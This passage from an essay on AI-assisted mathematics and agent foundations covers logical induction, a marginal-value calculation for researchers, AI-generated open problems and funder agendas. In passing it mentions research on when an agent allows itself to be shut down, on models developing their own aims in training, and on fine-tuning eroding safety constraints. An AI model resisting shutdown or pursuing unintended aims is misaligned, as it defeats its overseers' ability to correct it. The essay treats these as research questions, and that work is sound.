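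A faster proof would not have answered the reviewer's objection to "Inductive Coherence". The reviewer accepted the paper's theorems but said nobody had explained why its properties were the right ones. MIRI answered with a better definition, the trading rule behind logical induction.

There are two reasons to think that good definitions will also become easier to find. First, people choose definitions partly by what they can prove from them, which is how Garrabrant and colleagues judged their rule. If proofs take hours instead of months, a researcher can propose dozens of definitions of a goal with limited scope and quickly learn which ones let the broom carry water but not seize the town's buckets. This works only if people have agreed on the test cases and stated them precisely enough for a machine to check.

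The other reason is that AI systems can also write down problems. The mathematician Lionel Levine said in the same discussion that while he was writing a survey paper, *Math for AI Safety: An Invitation for Mathematicians*, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, organised into eight research agendas. With formal statements this easy to generate, the scarce skill is recognising which ones capture something people care about. A proof checker can't help with that, because it only confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions.

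AI theorem-proving changes how much one more researcher adds. Suppose a researcher has a 50% chance of proving a stated conjecture within three years, and an AI system independently has an 80% chance. Adding the researcher raises the chance of a proof from 80% to 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%, a gain of 10 percentage points. Now suppose the same researcher has only a 20% chance of finding a good definition for another problem, and AI independently has a 5% chance. Adding the researcher raises the chance of success from 5% to 1 − 0.8 × 0.95 = 24%, a gain of 19 points. If the two problems are equally important, the researcher should choose the second, even though success there is much less likely.

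The conclusion depends heavily on the 80% chance that AI proves the conjecture. If the chance is only 3%, about the rate in Epoch's runs, the researcher adds 48.5 points and should choose the conjecture after all. Most conjectures in agent foundations have had far less attention than famous open problems in mathematics, so they may be easier for AI to prove. Researchers can check this with little effort by giving an AI system their conjecture before spending a year on it.

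As proofs become easier to produce, researchers will also be tempted to study whatever machines can prove. One participant in the 2026 discussion, who thought many of these problems ill-defined or too hard, said that researchers must formalise them in a way that is tractable without losing their relevance to AI. Machines will make it easier to tell whether a formalisation is tractable, but not whether it is still relevant to AI.

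### What mathematicians could work on

The discussion began with a post by a mathematician whose colleagues fear that AI will take their jobs. A year earlier, they responded to talk of AI risk with incredulous stares, but now they also ask what they should do. Some senior researchers are moving to AI companies, and the mathematician believes they haven't spent even five minutes thinking about existential risk. The mathematician mainly wanted them to hear the arguments before deciding, and saw recruiting them to alignment research as a more ambitious goal.

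Several people took up the ambitious goal anyway. One recalled that MIRI used to describe alignment as more a maths problem than a programming one, and had tried to divide it into pieces that mathematicians would enjoy. Another asked whether that attempt had ever drawn in someone who would otherwise have lost interest, or produced obviously useful work.

In a new attempt, Levine has put the generated problems into a public collection where mathematicians can work on them together. He announced it the day it opened and described it as very much a work in progress. A long list lets people with different training find something they can start on, which was one of Kwa's hopes for a discussion of the field's problems. But people who know the subject need to sort an AI-written list carefully, or mathematicians may spend time on questions whose answers nobody needs.

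Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, doubted that anyone can usefully point newcomers to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. He said that people don't seem inclined to keep working on unresolved questions for years while staying willing to revise their basic concepts. He roughly estimated that even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. He suggested research on increasing human intelligence instead.

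His view fits the record of undefined problems better than it fits the whole field, though logical uncertainty is an exception. Levine's collection seems best suited to problems that are already close to a precise statement, which AI systems are also likely to solve first. Mathematicians could add more by choosing among definitions, which one commenter described as an underrated part of their job, since they invent new languages for things nobody had seen before.

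Another risk is that more mathematics will mainly make AI more capable. One participant thought this had been its main effect on AI so far, and saw little reason to expect a change. The objection applies more to a theory of reasoning that helps with any AI system than to a theorem about when an agent allows itself to be shut down.

### What funders choose now

AISI's agenda shows which parts of the subject a government funder finds attractive. It is part of the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Most problems on the agenda's learning-theory list are about how training shapes a model, such as why different training runs end in different solutions, or how quickly a model loses its safety constraints during further fine-tuning.

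Three of the questions are close to agent foundations:

- **Simple hypotheses that a computer can use.** AISI asks for a way of writing hypotheses that favours simple ones, as AIXI does, but lets an agent calculate both its best plan and its regret in a reasonable time. The question draws on Vanessa Kosoy's work.
- **Agents that call other programs.** AI systems already run code and consult other models. AISI asks for a formal model of an agent with such a channel, a procedure that learns what the program at the other end does without asking it too many questions, and a proof of how well the agent performs.
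- **Goals that arise in training.** AISI asks whether training has distinct phases in which a model does or doesn't develop aims of its own, and whether researchers could reconstruct those aims from records of the training.

The first two questions address the strongest complaint from 2016, that MIRI's guarantees held only after unlimited time. AISI says it wants guarantees for agents that can run on the hardware of leading AI systems, so that proofs apply to real systems and not just idealised ones. The third question comes close to the missing theorem about when a system has a goal, though answering it would require evidence from training instead of from behaviour alone.

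Participants in the 2026 discussion also directed mathematicians to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports work on mathematical foundations for AI safety, and to Resolution, a new research organisation formerly called Sequent. Resolution has recruited for agent foundations, and its founders take seriously the idea that deep theories of intelligence are still to be discovered. It also plans to automate alignment research. One researcher who discussed a job there worried that this would also speed up AI capabilities, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research. The plan also needs AI systems whose open-ended research satisfies experts, and neither of the two results that Kirgis and colleagues tested satisfied them.
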